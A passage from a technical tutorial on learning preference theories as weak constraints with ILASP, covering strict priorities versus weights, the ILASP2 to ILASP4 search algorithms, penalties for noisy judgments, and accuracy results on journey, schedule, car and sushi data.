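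A cycle would make an answer set dominate itself, which is impossible because dominance requires a difference between two lists. Law and colleagues therefore state that no hypothesis can satisfy a cyclic chain of cautious orderings. Even without cycles, there may be no solution because the user's hypothesis space may be too restrictive.

The proof also rules out a more ordinary pattern of judgments. Suppose a traveller doesn't notice differences of less than 100 metres, so she judges a 590-metre walk to be as good as one of 500 metres or one of 680 metres, but prefers 500 metres to 680. Each judgment is reasonable, but no set of weak constraints reproduces all three, because under weak constraints two options that both tie with a third must also tie with each other.

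Weak constraints also cannot express incomparability, whether it reflects a lack of information or a view that two values have no common measure. CP-nets can leave two options unranked, as can some preferences in asprin, another system for ranking answer sets. One such preference ranks an option above another only if the first option's faults are a proper subset of the second's, so it does not rank a journey whose only fault is a bus against one whose only fault is a long walk. Law and colleagues note that the learning task could in principle use such preferences, but they designed ILASP's algorithms for weak constraints, which are part of the ASP standard.

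A theory can't distinguish between two options that differ only in features nobody recorded. The car study described each car by its body type, transmission, engine capacity and fuel type, which allows 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 40 descriptions. Two cars with the same description tie under every theory, even if one costs twice as much. Law and colleagues did not require the sushi theories to reproduce every judgment, because a participant might care about something missing from the data. ILASP can use a recorded feature only if a mode declaration allows it or the user includes it in a rule written by hand.

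### Strict priority or a heavy weight

A higher level takes absolute priority over a lower one, which sounds much stronger than a large weight. In practice the judgments may be unable to tell the two apart. Suppose each answer set has a cost h(A) at level 2 and a cost d(A) at level 1, and d(A) always lies between 0 and D. Put both on one level and multiply the first by a whole number M greater than D:

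total(A) = M · h(A) + d(A).

If h(A) < h(B), the difference is at least 1, so this term puts A's total at least M below B's. The other term can offset at most D of that, so A still has the lower total. If h(A) = h(B), the ranking depends on d, as it did with two levels. The single level therefore gives the same ranking as the two levels. Repeating the step merges any number of levels.

The four journeys from the tutorial in the first section provide an example. The traveller there avoids walking through high-crime areas first, buses second and walking distance third. No journey involves more than 2,000 metres of walking, so a weight of 2,001 for each bus is enough. Buses and walking then add up to at most 4,002, so each walk through a high-crime area gets 4,003:

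| Journey | High-crime walks | Buses | Metres walked | Total on one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 500 | 2,501 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 4,001 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4,002 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 7,004 |

The order is the same as with three levels. If journey D involved 2,500 metres of walking, however, the ranked levels would still place it above C, while the single level would place it below. If the traveller still preferred D, a heavier weight in the single-level theory would fit that judgment too. No finite number of judgments can therefore establish a strict priority, although one judgment can refute it. In the manual's interview task, the two forms are equivalent. The penalty for pairs of slots on different days never exceeds 54, so a weight of 55 for each slot on the unwanted course gives the same ranking of all 512 timetables.

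ILASP's preference for short hypotheses doesn't settle the matter. Law and colleagues measure the length of a weak constraint by the conditions in its body, so a higher level costs no more than a heavier weight. If both versions are in the space, ILASP may return either. In most experiments only one was available:

| Experiment | Allowed weights | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Journeys | 1, distance of the leg | 3 |
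| Cars | 1, −1, engine capacity | 5 |
| Sushi | 1, −1, value of an attribute such as oiliness or price | 5 |

With these weights, ILASP can rank priorities easily but has few ways to trade one against another. In the journey space, putting buses and walking distance on the same level makes one bus equivalent to one metre of walking. For cars, sushi and a later set of journeys with deliberate errors in the judgments, Law and colleagues also restricted ILASP to one weak constraint per level. This speeds up the search, but penalties from different constraints can no longer add up. The ranked levels in the resulting theories are therefore not evidence that the participants refused to make trade-offs.

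A traveller who does make trade-offs may appear to have priorities they don't have. Suppose someone doesn't care about crime and treats each bus as equivalent to 1,500 metres of walking. The totals for journeys A, B, C and D are 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,500, so the traveller ranks them in alphabetical order. The space of 117 rules doesn't contain this theory, but it does contain one that reproduces all six pairwise judgments:

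```
:~ mode(L,bus), crime(L,R), R > 4. [1@3, L, R]
:~ mode(L,bus). [1@2, L]
:~ mode(L,walk), metres(L,D). [D@1, L, D]
```

According to these constraints, the traveller's first concern is to avoid buses through high-crime areas. Only journey D includes such a bus, so the first constraint ranks D last for a reason unrelated to the traveller.

Adding `#weight(1500)` to the declaration would bring the true theory into the space. ILASP would prefer it to the false theory because it has three conditions rather than six. The user doesn't need to know the exact figure, because any weight from 1,001 to 1,999 reproduces the six judgments. For the same reason, a learned weight of 1,500 would look far more precise than the evidence justifies.

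## How ILASP finds the shortest set of priorities

Given the judgments and a hypothesis space, ILASP looks for the hypothesis that reproduces every example with the fewest literals (conditions and conclusions). It encodes the learning task as another answer set program, in which each answer set represents one hypothesis, and runs Clingo, a general-purpose ASP solver, to find the best answer set. Trying all hypotheses in order of length would take too long, since even the interview space contains over a million short ones.

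### Encoding the task as a program

*Online appendix for the paper Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) describes the encoding for ILASP2, the first version that could learn weak constraints. The program has an atom for each candidate rule, such as `in_h(r2)` for rule r2, and a choice rule lets Clingo make any combination of these atoms true. The rules whose atoms are true form the hypothesis. Each candidate rule appears in the program with its atom as an extra condition, so it takes effect only if Clingo selects it.

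To check the examples, the program builds answer sets of the background knowledge and hypothesis inside its own answer set. It builds one for each positive example, which must fit the description, and two for each brave ordering, where the first must dominate the second. The candidate weak constraints can't appear in their usual form, because Clingo would then minimise their penalties instead of comparing them. The encoding turns them into ordinary rules that record penalties. For example, `:~ by_bus(L). [1@2, L]` becomes:

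```
w(1, 2, args(L, r2), X) :- in_as(by_bus(L), X), as(X), in_h(r2).
```

If leg L is by bus in answer set X and the hypothesis contains r2, then X has a penalty of 1 at level 2. Other rules add up the penalties at each level and determine which answer set dominates. A hard constraint then rejects any hypothesis for which a brave ordering fails.

### ILASP2 step by step

Negative examples and cautious orderings are harder to encode. For a brave ordering, Clingo only has to produce one suitable pair of answer sets along with the hypothesis. With a negative example or a cautious ordering, one answer set or pair can prove that a hypothesis makes a mistake, but not that it makes none. ILASP2 therefore works in rounds:

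1. Find the shortest hypothesis that covers the positive examples and brave orderings and that no recorded mistake excludes.
2. Look for a mistake, either an answer set that fits a negative example or a pair that breaks a cautious ordering.
3. If there is one, record it, exclude every hypothesis that shares it, and go back to step 1.
4. If there is none, return the hypothesis.

Law and colleagues illustrate this with the interview schedule of two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday. The academic is busy in the first Monday slot, which the background knowledge records as `busy(m,1)`. (The paper prints `busy(1,1)`, but the example only works with `busy(m,1)`.) There are two positive examples:

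- **e1:** both Tuesday slots taken and the second Monday slot free
- **e2:** the second Monday slot and the first Tuesday slot taken

A negative example forbids any schedule that uses the first Monday slot, and a cautious ordering makes e1 better than e2. To keep the search short, suppose that the hypothesis space contains only two rules:

```
C   :- busy(D,S), assign(D,S).
W   :~ assign(D,S). [1@1, D]
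```

C forbids interviews in busy slots, and W adds a penalty for each day used. The four possible hypotheses are the empty one, W alone (one literal), C alone (two literals) and both together (three literals).

ILASP2 starts with the empty hypothesis, which covers both positive examples but also allows a schedule with only the first Monday slot taken. The negative example forbids this schedule, so ILASP2 records it and excludes every hypothesis that still allows it. This also eliminates W, since a weak constraint never removes an answer set.

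The shortest remaining hypothesis is C. It keeps the busy slot free, but it has no weak constraints, so all schedules tie and the cautious ordering fails. ILASP2 records a pair of schedules that should not tie. The first consists of both Tuesday slots, and the second consists of the second Monday slot and the first Tuesday slot. After that, a hypothesis must either rule out one of these schedules or rank the first above the second.

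Only the combination of C and W is left. With the busy slot ruled out, e1 fits one schedule, which uses one day, and e2 fits two, each of which uses two days. The ordering therefore holds for every pair, and ILASP2 returns both rules.

Steps 1 and 2 take only one run of Clingo because of how the encoding scores hypotheses. The score is 2 for each literal, plus 1 if the answer set contains no mistake. Clingo minimises this score, so among hypotheses of equal length it returns one with a mistake if there is one, and the score is then even. An odd score means that none of the shortest remaining hypotheses makes a mistake. In the example, the scores are 0, 4 and 7.

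For each length, the original ILASP listed every faulty hypothesis, meaning one that covered the positive examples but broke a negative one, and added a constraint against each. Law and colleagues compared it with ILASP2 on learning the rules of sudoku from a space of 283 candidate rules. The original found 332,437 faulty hypotheses before the first solution and took 486.2 seconds. ILASP2 recorded 9 mistakes and took 0.69 seconds, about 700 times faster.

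Cautious orderings are also manageable because ILASP2 records only the pairs that a proposed hypothesis gets wrong. One ordering in the manual's timetable example covered 2,048 pairs, and ILASP2 doesn't need a separate requirement for each of them.

### ILASP2i: adding examples one at a time

The journey task has no negative examples or cautious orderings, so ILASP2 can solve it in a single round. That round can still be too large to run, because the program must build an answer set for every positive example and two more for every brave ordering. In 2016 experiments by Law and colleagues, ILASP2 ran out of memory on journey tasks with more than 200 examples.

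ILASP2i uses only the examples it needs. It starts with an empty hypothesis and looks for an example that the hypothesis does not cover. It adds this counterexample to a list, runs ILASP2 on the list alone, and checks the new hypothesis against all the examples. The search ends when no counterexamples are left.

In their 2020 overview, Law and colleagues trace the process on the three coins from the first section, now with four tosses. ILASP2i adds the first two tosses to its list, and these two are enough to learn the general rules. The rules also cover the other two tosses, so ILASP2i never adds those to the list.

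On scheduling tasks with 200 orderings, ILASP2i took 63.4 seconds for three-day timetables, compared with 291.9 for ILASP2, and 124.2 seconds for five-day ones, compared with 1,141.8. Memory use on the five-day task fell from about 8.4 GB to 0.5 GB. With 200 journey examples, ILASP2i was over a hundred times faster than ILASP2. The gain depends on which counterexamples the search finds. ILASP2i solved the four-day task in 40.3 seconds, faster than the three-day one, because the search happened to find more useful examples. If every example is necessary, ILASP2i is slower than ILASP2.

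### ILASP3 and ILASP4: conditions on the hypothesis

ILASP2i works poorly when examples have penalties, which allow a hypothesis that doesn't cover a mistaken judgment to be penalized rather than rejected. Each counterexample then adds only a small penalty, so ILASP2i may have to collect many similar ones before covering them becomes worthwhile. ILASP3, released in 2017, translates each counterexample into conditions on the rules in the hypothesis. It then checks which other examples depend on the same conditions, so that a hypothesis that violates those conditions incurs the penalties for all those examples at once.

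*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* explains in an appendix how this works for weak constraints. Take two answer sets A₁ and A₂, and let Δₗ(R) be the penalty that candidate R gives A₁ at level l minus the penalty it gives A₂. If the background knowledge has no weak constraints, a hypothesis H ranks A₁ above A₂ exactly when there is a level l such that

Σ Δₗ(R) < 0, and Σ Δₘ(R) = 0 for every m > l,

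where each sum runs over the rules R in H. The differences are fixed numbers, so the only unknown is which rules H contains.

The journeys a, b and c from the section on ordering examples show how the search uses these conditions. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Level | Literals | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime: walks through high-crime areas | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
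| Buses: number of buses | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Walking: metres walked | 1 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |

The traveller prefers a to b, a to c, and c to b. The search could then run as follows:

| Round | Shortest hypothesis | Judgment it fails | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | a better than b | Include Crime or Walking |
| 2 | Walking | a better than c | Include Buses |
| 3 | Buses and Walking | c better than b | Include Crime, or include Walking without Buses |
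| 4 | Crime and Buses | None | |

The third condition comes from the differences between c and b, which are −1 for Crime, 1 for Buses and −1,000 for Walking. Crime puts c first at level 3. Without Crime, Buses would put b first at level 2, so Walking can decide the comparison only if Buses is absent too. Since the second condition requires Buses, the hypothesis must include Crime. Clingo needs only the conditions and the lengths of the rules to find each new hypothesis, so it no longer has to process the journeys.

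The conditions stay short here because each journey has one answer set. When a description fits many answer sets, ILASP3's conditions must cover all of them to hold exactly when the hypothesis reproduces the example, and they can become extremely long. ILASP4 uses shorter conditions that every correct hypothesis must meet, although some incorrect hypotheses may meet them too. For a cautious ordering, it takes one pair that the current hypothesis gets wrong and requires the next hypothesis to order that pair correctly or rule out one of the two answer sets. The same ordering may produce another counterexample later, but each round is usually much quicker.

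The 2021 paper compares running times in seconds on tasks that involve weak constraints. It tests two variants of ILASP4 with similar results, and the table gives the first:

| Task | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day schedules | 10.14 | 17.01 | 3.83 |
| Four-day schedules | 29.04 | 36.16 | 5.17 |
| Five-day schedules | 53.84 | 22.63 | 6.55 |
| Agent moving through a grid | 84.51 | 63.38 | 38.63 |
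| Journeys | 1.35 | 2.92 | 1.54 |

ILASP4 is much faster on schedules, where the examples are incomplete and many orderings are cautious. On journeys, ILASP2i is slightly faster because it doesn't spend time on translation. Users can still choose between the algorithms, since Law and colleagues updated the older ones to accept every kind of example.

All these versions start by listing every rule in the hypothesis space, so a large space is still a problem, as the running times in the recipe study will show.

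### What ILASP guarantees

Law, Russo and Broda (2015), in *Proof of the Soundness and Completeness of ILASP2*, prove that the algorithm finds exactly the shortest solutions if it terminates. Later papers extend the main guarantees to ILASP2i, ILASP3 and ILASP4. There are three of them:

- **Soundness:** the hypothesis reproduces every example that has no penalty attached.
- **Optimality:** no shorter hypothesis in the space does so. If examples have penalties, ILASP minimises the length plus the penalties for the examples it fails to cover.
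- **Termination:** the search ends if grounding produces a finite program. This fails only for programs that keep generating new terms, such as one that derives `n(X+1)` from `n(X)`. Weak constraints can't cause this, because they derive nothing.

Two quite different sets of priorities may both be the shortest and fit the judgments equally well. ILASP2 is proven to find all the shortest solutions, but later versions are guaranteed to find only one. A user who sees only one solution gets no warning that others exist.

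Because of these guarantees, if ILASP reports that a task is unsatisfiable, no set of priorities in the space reproduces all the judgments. The cause may be the judgments or the space. If all the judgments are strict, contain no cycle and concern options with different descriptions, the space must be too small, because an unrestricted space could give each option its own penalty. In that case, adding candidates to the space is better than discarding judgments.

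ILASP can still be slow to find an answer. Law and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task has any solution is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Proposed solutions to problems in NP, the first level, can be checked quickly, but at the second level even the check can be as hard as an NP problem. Here, checking a hypothesis against negative examples and cautious orderings may require searching through all its answer sets.

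Adding ordering examples or contexts doesn't change the task's complexity class, so learning preferences is in no harder a class than learning the other kinds of rule. The worst case is still very slow for any known algorithm. The complexity result applies to tasks without variables, and grounding a task with variables can make it much larger. Journey tasks are easier than the general case because their contexts are lists of facts and their hypotheses contain only weak constraints. Checking a hypothesis then means adding up penalties, which puts the problem in NP.

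### FastLAS and tasks without orderings

FastLAS, a related system by Law and collaborators, uses the examples to build a much smaller set of candidate rules than the whole hypothesis space, while still including at least one best solution. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) shows the difference on a toy task about which birds fly, where ILASP (run with `--version=4`) lists ten candidate rules and FastLAS, given one example, keeps one. FastLAS can handle tens of thousands of examples, and it lets users replace "shortest" with their own definition of the best hypothesis.

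FastLAS 2.2.0, the version in the July 2026 tutorial, has no ordering examples and can't learn weak constraints. Its method suits rules with a conclusion, because each example states which conclusions should or should not follow in one situation. A weak constraint has no conclusion, and whether it helps depends on the penalties it gives to two situations and on the other weak constraints in the hypothesis. A single situation therefore gives little basis for choosing candidates.

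D'Asaro therefore turns a preference task about sushi into a classification task. Instead of comparing pieces, the user says which ones they like. The example has six pieces. The user likes two oily pieces of seafood and dislikes two lean pieces of seafood and two oily maki rolls. With shorter variable names, FastLAS learns:

```
likes(S) :- oiliness(S,V), V >= 3, seafood(S), sushi(S).
```

The threshold of 3 is the lowest oiliness among the pieces the user likes.

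This rule is easy to read, but it gives much less information than a ranking. Six pieces form 15 pairs, and the rule separates a liked piece from a disliked one in only 8 of them. It doesn't show which of the two liked pieces is better, or whether lean seafood is worse than an oily roll. It has no priority levels or weights, so it can't represent a trade-off. Law and colleagues saw this weakness in earlier systems that learned ratings such as good and poor.

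The reformulation also needs different data. Someone who prefers one piece to another may like both or neither, so pairwise judgments don't provide the labels that FastLAS requires. A user could still use the comparisons by making each pair an example and learning a rule for when the first option is better. But the learned rules could then produce a cycle of preferences, which weak constraints cannot do.

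For tasks like the journeys, FastLOAS may be a better alternative to ILASP than either reformulation, since it accepts brave orderings directly.

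## Handling contradictory and mistaken judgments

People who compare many pairs of options sometimes contradict themselves or give an answer they didn't mean. By default, a hypothesis in ILASP must reproduce every judgment, so one contradiction can leave the task with no solution. If the user assigns a penalty to a judgment, a hypothesis can miss that judgment and incur the penalty instead.

### When a solution exists

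In their 2015 paper, Law and colleagues worked out which tasks have a solution if the hypothesis space is unrestricted. Three conditions are necessary:

- The background knowledge must allow every situation that a positive example describes.
- No positive example may contain the whole description of a negative one, because the task would then require and forbid the same situation.
- The cautious orderings must not form a cycle.

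Slightly stronger conditions guarantee a solution. No positive example may contain the whole description of any other example, and the brave and cautious orderings taken together must not form a cycle. Law and colleagues prove this by constructing a solution in which each situation has its own marker and its own priority level. For three journeys ranked a, b, c, the weak constraints would be:

```
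:~ is_a. [-1@3]
:~ is_b. [-1@2]
:~ is_c. [-1@1]
```

Journey a earns a reward at level 3, where the others earn none, and b beats c in the same way at level 2. These constraints only encode the judgments themselves, so they would rank any fourth journey last, whatever its merits. A theory may therefore fit every judgment without reflecting any of the person's priorities.

A cycle of brave orderings doesn't always rule out a solution. Take the interview schedule with two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday, and a penalty of 1 for each slot used. Three descriptions each name one slot that the academic takes, and leave the rest open:

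- **M1:** the first Monday slot
- **M2:** the second Monday slot
- **T1:** the first Tuesday slot

The brave orderings "M1 is better than M2", "M2 is better than T1" and "T1 is better than M1" all hold even though they form a cycle, because the same description can stand for different schedules. A schedule with only the named slot has a penalty of 1, while the full schedule fits every description and has a penalty of 4. M2 can therefore stand for the full schedule in the first ordering and for a single interview in the second.

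A cycle like this is possible only if some situation fits at least two answer sets and the orderings on both sides of it are brave. Changing only one ordering in a cautious cycle to a brave one still leaves it unsatisfiable, because the remaining cautious orderings already imply the opposite ordering for every pair of answer sets.

Each journey has only one answer set, so no weak constraints can satisfy a cycle of strict judgments about journeys, whether the orderings are brave or cautious. The same is true of the cyclic answers in the car survey. A single strict judgment in a cycle of ties also makes the cycle impossible to satisfy, as with the traveller who doesn't notice differences of less than 100 metres. If every judgment in a cycle is "at least as good", ranking all the options equally satisfies them.

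Users can look for contradictions before running ILASP. If someone has judged every pair as better, worse or equal, checking every group of three options is enough, because any contradiction will appear in at least one group. Ten cars make 120 groups. If the person judged only some of the pairs, this check can miss contradictions that involve four or more options.

### Example penalties and the score

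Removing one judgment from each cycle would make the task solvable, but a cycle doesn't reveal which judgment is wrong. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* instead attaches a penalty to each example, either a positive integer or infinity. The score of a hypothesis H is

S(H) = |H| + Σ pen(e), over all examples e that H fails to reproduce,

where |H| is its length in literals and pen(e) is the penalty of example e. ILASP returns a hypothesis with the lowest score. In a journey task, the descriptions keep the infinite penalty that ILASP gives by default, and only the orderings have finite ones. If someone gives the same judgment twice, the user can enter it under two identifiers, and a hypothesis that misses it then pays twice.

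Suppose three journeys differ only in the length of the walk, which is 200, 500 or 900 metres. The traveller says that 200 is better than 500, 500 is better than 900, and 900 is better than 200. Each judgment has a penalty of p. The empty hypothesis makes all three journeys equal, so it misses every judgment and scores 3p. No hypothesis can reproduce more than two. One that reproduces two and has length k scores k + p, which is lower than 3p only if

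k < 2p.

The constraint that penalises each metre walked has two conditions, so k = 2. With p = 1, it scores 3, the same as the empty hypothesis, and ILASP may return either. With p = 2, it scores 4 and the empty hypothesis scores 6, so ILASP learns the constraint and leaves the judgment "900 is better than 200" unsatisfied.

This judgment was not necessarily the mistaken one. Suppose the 900-metre journey also avoids a bus that the other two require. A theory that puts avoiding buses first and walking less second would then also reproduce two judgments, but would give up "500 is better than 900" instead. It has three conditions and scores 3 + p, so ILASP always prefers the walking constraint, which scores 2 + p. A difference of one condition therefore determines which judgment ILASP gives up. In a larger task, other judgments about buses and walking would usually have more influence than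 length.

Giving every ordering a finite penalty also removes a useful warning. The empty hypothesis is then always a possible solution to a journey task, so ILASP no longer reports the task as unsatisfiable when judgments contradict each other.

### Choosing the penalties

Adding k literals that gain m judgments and lose n others improves the score if k < p(m − n). With a penalty of p = 1, adding three literals requires a net gain of at least four judgments. With p = 4, a net gain of one is enough, so a single mistaken judgment can add a false priority to the theory. ILASP misses real priorities if penalties are too low and fits mistaken judgments if they are too high.

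Law and colleagues show the effect in their manual with the rules of four-by-four Sudoku. The full rules have 26 literals, 17 for the choice rule that fills the cells and 3 for each of the three constraints. The task has one positive example, part of a valid grid, and three negative examples, each of which breaks a different constraint:

| Penalty of the positive example | Penalties of the negative examples | What ILASP returns | Score |
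|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10, 10 | Nothing | 10 |
| 100 | 10, 10, 10 | The full rules | 26 |
| 100 | 1, 4, 4 | The rules without one constraint | 24 |

In the last case, a constraint of length 3 would save a penalty of only 1, so ILASP leaves it out.

ILASP can ignore rare examples if their penalties are too low. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* includes a task on video data with 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, where the group of people meeting changes in only 22 pairs. The researchers gave those 22 a penalty of 100 each, because with a penalty of 1 ILASP would probably have treated them as errors and learned nothing. The same can happen with preferences. If only three of a traveller's 200 comparisons depend on a walk through a high-crime area, a constraint with three conditions can reduce the total penalty by at most 3 when p = 1, which only offsets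 its length. A theory that includes the constraint then scores no better than one without it, however strongly the traveller feels. The user can raise the penalties for those three judgments or, better, ask more questions about such walks.

Some other learners, such as HYPER/N, require the user to state what proportion of the examples is wrong. The 2018 paper counts it as an advantage that ILASP needs no such estimate. But choosing a penalty involves a similar guess. Suppose each judgment is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and each extra literal makes a hypothesis half as plausible before any judgments are in. The most probable hypothesis is then the one with the lowest score if

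p = log₂((1 − ε)/ε).

A penalty of 1 corresponds to one wrong judgment in three, a penalty of 2 to one in five, and a penalty of 4 to one in seventeen. These figures are only a rough guide, because halving the plausibility for each literal is an arbitrary choice.

### The noisy-journey experiment

The main test of penalties on preferences is an experiment with simulated journeys in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*. For each task, the researchers chose a target theory of one to three weak constraints and used it to generate up to 200 judgments. In half of these, one journey was better than the other, and in the rest the two were equally good. The researchers then gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the judgments the wrong operator, replacing `<` with `>` and `=` with `!=`. Every judgment had a penalty of 1, and each result is an average over 50 tasks.

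Average accuracy was over 90% even with 20% of the judgments wrong, not much lower than with 5% wrong. This was high enough to suggest that the hypothesis space might be too narrow for ILASP to learn a bad theory, whatever the errors. The researchers therefore ran further tests with up to 100 judgments, 40% of them wrong, and accuracy fell to just under 80%.

The score helps explain why ILASP tolerated so many errors. When 40 of 200 judgments are wrong, the target theory has a penalty of 40 and a length of at most 9, since each of its constraints has at most three conditions. A competing theory can score better only by reproducing some of the false judgments without failing to reproduce as many true ones. This is difficult for a short theory if the errors have no pattern.

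If most of the judgments are wrong, the same reasoning leads to the opposite theory. The paper reports this in a separate test on simple logical relations, where ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than" once false labels outnumbered true ones.

With 200 judgments, 20% of them wrong, ILASP3 took just over 60 seconds on average. The choice of algorithm matters more when examples have penalties. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* compares how long the ILASP versions take to learn which graphs contain a loop that visits every node once, with 5% of the graphs mislabelled. ILASP2i took 237 seconds with 60 graphs and failed to finish within 30 minutes with 120. With 180 graphs, ILASP3 took 63 seconds and ILASP4 took 47.

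The experiment favoured ILASP in two ways. The target theory was always in the hypothesis space, but a real person's priorities may not be. The errors also seem to have been random, as they were in a similar test on graphs in the same paper, while human errors may follow a pattern.

### What the missed judgments reveal

ILASP names each example that its hypothesis fails to reproduce, in a line such as `% Warning: example 'b' treated as noise`. The word "noise" suggests a mistake, but a judgment can end up on this list for other reasons. The person may have changed their mind during the interview, or they may care about something that the contexts don't record. A missed judgment adds the same penalty to the score in every case, but the remedies differ:

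| Cause | Pattern among the missed judgments | Answer when asked again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Scattered | Changes | Correct the judgment |
| A change of mind | Mostly from one part of the interview | Early answers change, recent ones stay the same | Learn from the recent judgments |
| A missing consideration | Involve options with something in common | Stays the same | Record the feature and allow it in the hypothesis space |

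Numbering the orderings in the sequence the person gave them makes a change of mind easier to spot. If the list pools several people's judgments, it may also reflect disagreement between them.

Missing considerations are easy to mistake for errors. The sushi study allowed for them by using penalties, even though every participant's ranking was consistent.

Suppose a traveller judges 45 pairs of journeys and the learned theory misses six, all involving a crowded bus. Deleting the six as mistakes would remove the only evidence that the traveller cares about crowding on buses. If the user adds crowding to the contexts and mode declarations, a constraint with two conditions (the leg is by bus, and it is crowded) might reproduce all six judgments. With p = 1, the score would then fall by 4. Sometimes the feature is already included, but the hypothesis space can't express how the person uses it.

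The list of missed judgments depends on which hypothesis ILASP returns, and another hypothesis with the same score might miss different ones. In the walking example, the list would contain only "900 is better than 200", although any of the three judgments could be the mistaken one. Asking again about every judgment in a cycle is safer.

Consistent errors may not appear on the list of judgments the theory misses. Someone who always overlooks the walk at the end of a bus journey may never contradict themselves. ILASP could then return a theory that ignores such walks and reproduces every judgment. Changing the penalties would not help, because there would be no missed judgments to penalize.

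Users can sometimes detect and remove a bias they already suspect. For example, if they suspect that a traveller favours whichever journey appears first on the screen, they can vary the order and include each journey's position in its context. If the mode declarations allow it, ILASP can then learn a weak constraint that rewards appearing first, and the user can delete that constraint before using the theory.

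## Accuracy on schedules, journeys, cars and sushi

ILASP's developers tested its preference learning in two ways. In simulations, they invented a set of priorities, generated judgments from it and checked whether ILASP could recover the same ranking. In tests with real people, they withheld some of each person's judgments and checked whether ILASP could predict them. Accuracy was between 84% and 93% in nearly all of these tests, but how much each figure means depends on how they chose the priorities or the withheld judgments.

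### Recovering invented priorities

Law and colleagues ran the first simulation in 2015 on the 512 possible interview timetables with nine optional slots. They drew 100 target theories at random, each made of one to three of the 184 candidate constraints described earlier. None of the theories ranked all timetables equally. For each target, they generated 20 sets of ordering examples and ran ILASP2 on every set, so each average covers 2,000 learning tasks.

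They scored a learned theory by comparing it with the target on all 130,816 pairs of timetables. The two theories agree on a pair if they rank the same timetable higher or if both rank the two equally. Constraints that differ from the target's can therefore get full marks if they produce the same ranking. Because ties are possible, chance is not 50%. For example, if the target penalises each slot used, an empty theory agrees with it on the 18% of pairs in which both timetables use the same number of slots.

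Accuracy reached about 90% with around ten examples. That is very few for 130,816 pairs, but the hypothesis space limited the target to about a million short hypotheses, and 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any one of them.

The descriptions in this test specified between five and nine of the nine slots. In a second test, the researchers fixed the number of examples and varied how many slots the descriptions specified. Examples were useful only if they specified more than half the slots, and accuracy was highest when they specified around 90%, or about eight slots.

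Less complete descriptions make a cautious ordering more informative, because it covers more pairs of timetables, but also less likely to hold. When a cautious ordering did not hold, the researchers entered the judgment as a brave ordering, which is less informative.

The 2016 journey experiment by Law and colleagues took its journey requests, and the means of transport and distances for each option, from one day in a simulator of city travel. The simulator had no crime ratings, so the researchers gave each leg a random rating from 1 to 5. They again drew 100 targets of one to three constraints, this time from the space of 117 journey rules. Each judgment compared a journey that was best under the target with an alternative that was not.

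Accuracy levelled off at about 85% after roughly 20 judgments. (The figure in the paper's introduction is at least 85% after around 40.) Accuracy rose to around 93% after 40 judgments when half of them were equality orderings. Asking about ties therefore helped after further strict judgments had stopped making much difference.

The random crime ratings probably made the task easier, because they were unrelated to distance or means of transport. In a real city, the areas with the most crime might also have the most buses. The judgments would then have to include some unusual journeys to show whether a traveller was avoiding crime or buses.

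A more serious limitation is that every target came from the learner's own hypothesis space, so the simulations provide no evidence that people's priorities take this form. The same limitation applies to the later journey test with deliberate errors.

### Predicting the choices of real people

*Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) tests ILASP3 on the car survey described earlier and on a sushi survey. For the car survey, researchers recruited 60 people in the United States through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the sushi survey, people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the researchers used the first 60 rankings. Each ranking gives 45 pairwise judgments, the same number per person as in the car survey. Seven attributes describe each kind of sushi: its style, major food group, minor food group, oiliness, price, how often people eat it, and how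 often shops sell it.

ILASP3 learned separate theories for each person. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing each person's judgments into ten parts and predicting each part after learning from the other nine.

Qomariyah and Kazakov (2017), in *Learning Binary Preference Relations*, had already tested three other methods on these surveys. A support vector machine turns each pair into a list of numbers and looks for a boundary between the pairs where the first option is better and those where the second is. A decision tree reaches its verdict through a series of questions about the attributes. Aleph, the older inductive logic programming system mentioned in the first section, learns rules such as "car A is better than car B if A is an SUV and B is a sedan". The average accuracies were:

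| Method | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | 0.880 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.76 |
| Decision tree | 0.747 | 0.81 |
| Aleph | 0.729 | 0.78 |

Law and colleagues suggest two reasons for ILASP3's lead over Aleph. Aleph adds one rule at a time and may miss the best combination, while ILASP3 finds a theory with the lowest possible score. Weak constraints can also express preferences that Aleph's rules can't. Suppose Aleph learned that SUVs are better than sedans and that automatics are better than manuals. The two rules conflict for a manual SUV and an automatic sedan, and Aleph has no priority levels to determine which rule takes precedence. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

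Law and colleagues copied the other methods' results instead of rerunning them, so the test conditions weren't entirely the same. Qomariyah and Kazakov had sorted engine sizes into small, medium and large, with 3.5 and 4.5 litres in the same class. ILASP3 received engine size as a number, so it could learn a preference for smaller engines with a single constraint. Some of its lead on cars may come from this difference in the data.

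ILASP3's lead of 0.03 over the decision tree on sushi is also small, and Law and colleagues don't report the spread of ILASP3's results. Qomariyah and Kazakov (2018) retested a decision tree on 60 sushi rankings in *Learning from Ordinal Data with Inductive Logic Programming in Description Logic*, and its accuracy was 0.787 instead of 0.809. That difference of 0.022 is almost as large as ILASP3's lead.

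### One participant's priorities

For the first participant in the car survey, one of the ten rounds produced these constraints:

```
:~ fuel(2). [1@4]
:~ body(1), transmission(2). [-1@3]
:~ engine_cap(V0). [V0@2, V0]
:~ body(1). [-1@1]
```

In the survey's coding, `fuel(2)` means non-hybrid, `body(1)` means sedan and `transmission(2)` means automatic. In order of importance, the participant:

1. prefers hybrids to other cars
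2. likes automatic sedans
3. wants a small engine
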